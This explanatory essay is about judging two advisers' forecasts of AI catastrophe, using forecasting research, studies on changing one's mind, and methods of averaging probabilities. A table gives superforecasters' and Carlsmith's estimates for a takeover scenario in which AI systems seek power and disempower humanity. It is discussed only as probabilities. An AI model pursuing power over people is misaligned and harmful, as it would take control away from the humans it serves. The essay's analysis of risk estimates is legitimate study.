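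The same change in advice can look better or worse depending on how it is described. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, gave 300 people summaries of COVID-19 guidance that emphasised either consistency or change. People read either that officials had recommended masks months ago and still did, or that officials had first advised against them. Those who read about changes rated scientists' expertise 0.44 points lower on a seven-point scale. In a second study, with 1,399 people, this negative effect disappeared when participants first read an explanation of why guidance changes as evidence improves.

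Audiences may respect a change of mind more if they see the evidence that prompted it. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) studied 84 entrepreneurs pitching to investors. The 20 who backed down when investors challenged them had about six times the odds of reaching the final. In experiments, observers thought that people who held out against factual evidence looked confident but unintelligent. The pattern reversed for matters of opinion. Readers who disagree about whether AI catastrophe is a matter of fact or opinion might therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same concession. Journals have retracted other papers by co-author Francesca Gino over concerns about data, so these results need independent replication.

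What a change of mind reveals about an expert depends on the way good experts differ from poor ones. In *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, Li (2007) models experts who differ both in how good their information is at first and in how much it improves, and shows that changing one's mind can be a sign of talent.

Suppose two experts answer a yes/no question, and each expert's first impression is right 60% of the time. The good expert's later evidence points to the right answer 90% of the time, so she follows it and changes her answer in 42% of cases. The weak expert's later evidence points to the right answer only 55% of the time, so he sensibly sticks with his first impression and never changes his answer.

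Suppose instead that the good expert is right 90% of the time at first and 95% later, while the weak one goes from 60% to 65%. If each expert follows the later evidence, the good one changes her answer in 14% of cases and the weak one in 47%. When an AI researcher reverses her position, a reader usually can't tell which of these situations applies.

### A question that stays open for decades

In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who updated often made more accurate late forecasts but not more accurate first ones. A forecast about 2100 is still close to a first forecast because most of the time before the outcome remains. Forecasters who updated in small steps did make more accurate first forecasts, but few public commentators have revised their estimates often enough for anyone to measure the size of their steps.

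Tetlock's hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions, which is the best reason to expect thinking style to matter for forecasts of AI catastrophe. But Tetlock had enough of those questions to see a pattern of good judgment, whereas the question about AI catastrophe by 2100 will give only one result.

Someone who waited until 2100 to find out which adviser had the better judgment would learn very little from survival alone. The first adviser gave a 99% chance of no catastrophe and the second gave 80%, so if none happens, that outcome favours the first by only 99 to 80, or about 1.24 to 1.

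### People already selected for ability and fluency

If a marker correlates at 0.20 with accuracy among forecasters in general, and prominent AI specialists vary only half as much on it, the correlation among the specialists would be about 0.10. Using the marker to pick the more accurate of two people would then work 53% of the time instead of 56%.

Selection can even turn a trait unrelated to ability into a sign of lower ability. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 25 are both able and fluent, 25 are only able, 25 are only fluent and 25 are neither. Fluency is unrelated to ability in this group. But if a conference invites everyone who has at least one of the two qualities, all 25 of the speakers who aren't fluent will be able, compared with half of the 50 fluent ones. An open-minded manner could mislead in the same way if television producers book guests who are either expert or pleasant to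 listen to.

A habit can still predict accuracy within a selected group, though. Among superforecasters, who were selected much more strictly than most public commentators, those who updated their forecasts in smaller steps were more accurate. But of these habits, updating in small steps is the hardest for a reader to observe.

### Once people know what audiences like

Changing one's mind in public is informative partly because people dislike doing it. John and colleagues found that people expected to look more intelligent if they backed down when the evidence was against them, but often refused anyway, apparently to save face. They were more willing to back down in private.

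People adapt to what others reward. In an experiment, Falk and Zimmermann (2017, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*) found that consistency was associated with skill, so other people valued it, which led people to act consistently. If audiences came to value revision instead, advisers would have a similar reason to revise their views.

Suppose there are equal numbers of good and poor judges, and 60% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones mention evidence against their own views. Someone who mentions such evidence then has a 60% chance of being a good judge. If the judges learn that readers like this habit, and half of those without it in each group adopt it, the figures rise to 80% of the good judges and 70% of the poor ones. Someone who mentions contrary evidence then has only a 53% chance of being a good judge.

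Someone who still doesn't mention any counterarguments has a 40% chance of being a good judge, the same as before. So lacking the habit can still be a useful warning, even when having it is no longer much evidence of good judgment. This assumes that good and poor judges are equally likely to imitate the habit, and that some people don't bother. Language models make imitation so easy that soon almost nobody may publish an essay without a paragraph of counterarguments.

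### Track records and other experts

People use track records when they have them. *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Onkal, Gonul and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from a source whose past forecasts had been accurate than a control group did. In GJP's data, markers of style added little once researchers knew a forecaster's record.

Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so it is more relevant to compare a person's forecast with expert opinion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts see a 0.3% chance that AI will lead to a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by mid-century. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. A reader can start from the experts' figures without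 judging anyone's personality. As Goldman would point out, the experts may share the same mistakes, but a reader's impression of how someone thinks is weak evidence that the person has avoided those mistakes.

She should also check that the probabilities she compares refer to the same thing. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when a problem has too many parts to keep in mind. Even a carefully chosen number means little without an event and a date. For example, someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe between now and 2100, and thinks the risk is the same every year, should give about 7% by 2050. The difference in dates therefore explains much of the apparent gap between 20% and the experts' 2%.

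### For and against deferring to superforecasters

GJP chose its superforecasters for accuracy, so if the adviser who says 1% is a superforecaster, that is a better reason to trust him than his style. People who follow AI disagree about how much weight to give it.

One reason to defer to superforecasters is that the risk of AI catastrophe depends on technical progress, regulation, how quickly businesses adopt AI and how people respond to danger, and nobody has a proven record on all of these. An "expert" may just be someone with a strong view about one of them. Many people also go into AI safety because they already think the danger is serious. If they are right, their work is some of the most important in history, so they have much more to lose by changing their minds than a superforecaster does by moving from 0.1% to 3%. Critics who dismiss superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI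 are also relying on their own views of AI to decide what good reasoning is.

The first argument against using these habits to choose whom to trust is superforecasters' record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because customers were paying for the results. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

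Critics add that superforecasters have passed a weaker test than experts such as mathematicians, whose colleagues can expose their mistakes. Some also doubt that superforecasters have studied the arguments. A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus said that the professional forecasters he had asked about AI risk often knew almost nothing about the case for it. That is an anecdote, but it makes their low estimates of the risk harder to interpret. Extinction looks very unlikely if a forecaster compares AI with earlier technologies, but not if she compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. A good record in geopolitics doesn't show which comparison is better.

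AI researchers have also made large errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 of them gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem of that kind. He found that company leaders came closest on the speed of progress, though they were slightly too optimistic. They also have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. So the recent record supports trusting particular people who forecast AI well more than it supports trusting AI specialists in general.

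In a 2023 review, Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each step in Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. These estimates help separate the question of how fast AI will advance from the question of how dangerous it will be.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant kind of AI becomes possible | 65% | 80% |
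| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three steps, so expecting slow AI progress can't explain their lower overall estimate. They disagreed with him most about disempowerment. Multiplying their six figures gives 0.2%, which is lower than their overall estimate because the group answered each question separately. Replacing only their 5% for disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40% raises the product to 1.7%.

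Most of the reviewers' arguments did not persuade Carlsmith, but he accepted that their estimates should change his view somewhat. If higher estimates from superforecasters would have made him more worried, then lower ones should make him less worried. This is a good reason to give their estimates some weight, though it doesn't show how much.

It makes sense to give their views more weight on some steps than on others. Their experience is most relevant to how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous failure. It is less relevant to how soon AI will reach some ability, which they have predicted poorly, and hardly relevant to whether permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, which is partly a question about values.

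A reader could also ask an AI instead of a person. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun publishing AI models' estimates of catastrophic risk. But the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. When the Institute tested models about a year earlier, the models also did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election, and much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over questions of this kind.

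### How far a marker should move the answer

With equal weights, 1% and 20% average to 10.5%. Suppose the reader has a marker that correlates at 0.20 with accuracy, which gives a correct-pick rate of 56%. If it favours the adviser who says 1%, she might give him 56% of the weight and the other adviser 44%:

0.56 × 1% + 0.44 × 20% ≈ 9.4%

If it favours the adviser who says 20%, the answer is 11.6%.

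Using a correct-pick rate as a weight is a simplification, because the rate doesn't measure how much more accurate one person is than the other. The best weights would depend on how large each person's errors usually are and whether the two people tend to make the same errors.

Whether forecasters average the probabilities or the logarithms of the odds matters more. Some average the logarithms, which treats a rise from 1% to 2% as about equal to a rise from 10% to 18%.

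| Weight on 1% and on 20% | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 56 and 44 | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 44 and 56 | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| 77 and 23 | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 23 and 77 | 15.6% | 10.7% |

Changing the averaging method moves the equal-weight answer about five times as far as using the marker does. The last two rows use the correct-pick rate for past accuracy in GJP. A long record on relevant questions would be useful, but neither adviser has one.

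The marker's real effect is probably smaller than a correlation of 0.20 implies. If the reader's impressions are as noisy as one GJP forecaster's ratings of rationales, the correlation drops to about 0.11. If the advisers also come from a group that varies half as much as usual, it drops to about 0.06. The weights are then 52 and 48, and the answer is 10.1% or 10.9%, depending on which adviser gets the larger weight. These figures still assume that the marker predicts accuracy on a question about 2100.

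Few decisions depend on such a small difference. For example, someone who uses the ordinary average and thinks a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 5% would support it whichever adviser seemed more open-minded.

### Safer ways to use the habits

Some uses of these habits need much less evidence to justify them, such as discounting an adviser who never revises his view and can't name any evidence against it. This relies on the absence of a habit, which is harder to fake than its presence, and it fits the finding that rationales were better at identifying weak forecasters than excellent ones. An estimate can reasonably stay constant if good and bad news cancel out. But since 2022 AI has gone from struggling with competition mathematics to solving long-standing research problems. Someone who has said 1% throughout should be able to explain why this progress doesn't make catastrophe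 more likely, and someone who has stayed at 20% should be able to name something that went better than he feared.

The reader can also use her impressions to decide whose reasoning to read first. If she picks the wrong person but still reads the other, she loses only an hour. If the first essay sets out the opposing case fairly, it will help her understand the second, even if the first author is the worse forecaster.

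Best of all, she or an interviewer can ask both advisers for probabilities on questions that have deadlines and on which they disagree, such as whether an independent tester will report a particular dangerous ability within a year. This will test their judgment of AI in the near future more than their judgment of extinction, and a single result could be luck. But if one says 60% and the other 30%, a yes favours the first by 2 to 1 and a no favours the second by 1.75 to 1. She would learn more about which of them to trust from either result than from reaching 2100 without a catastrophe.
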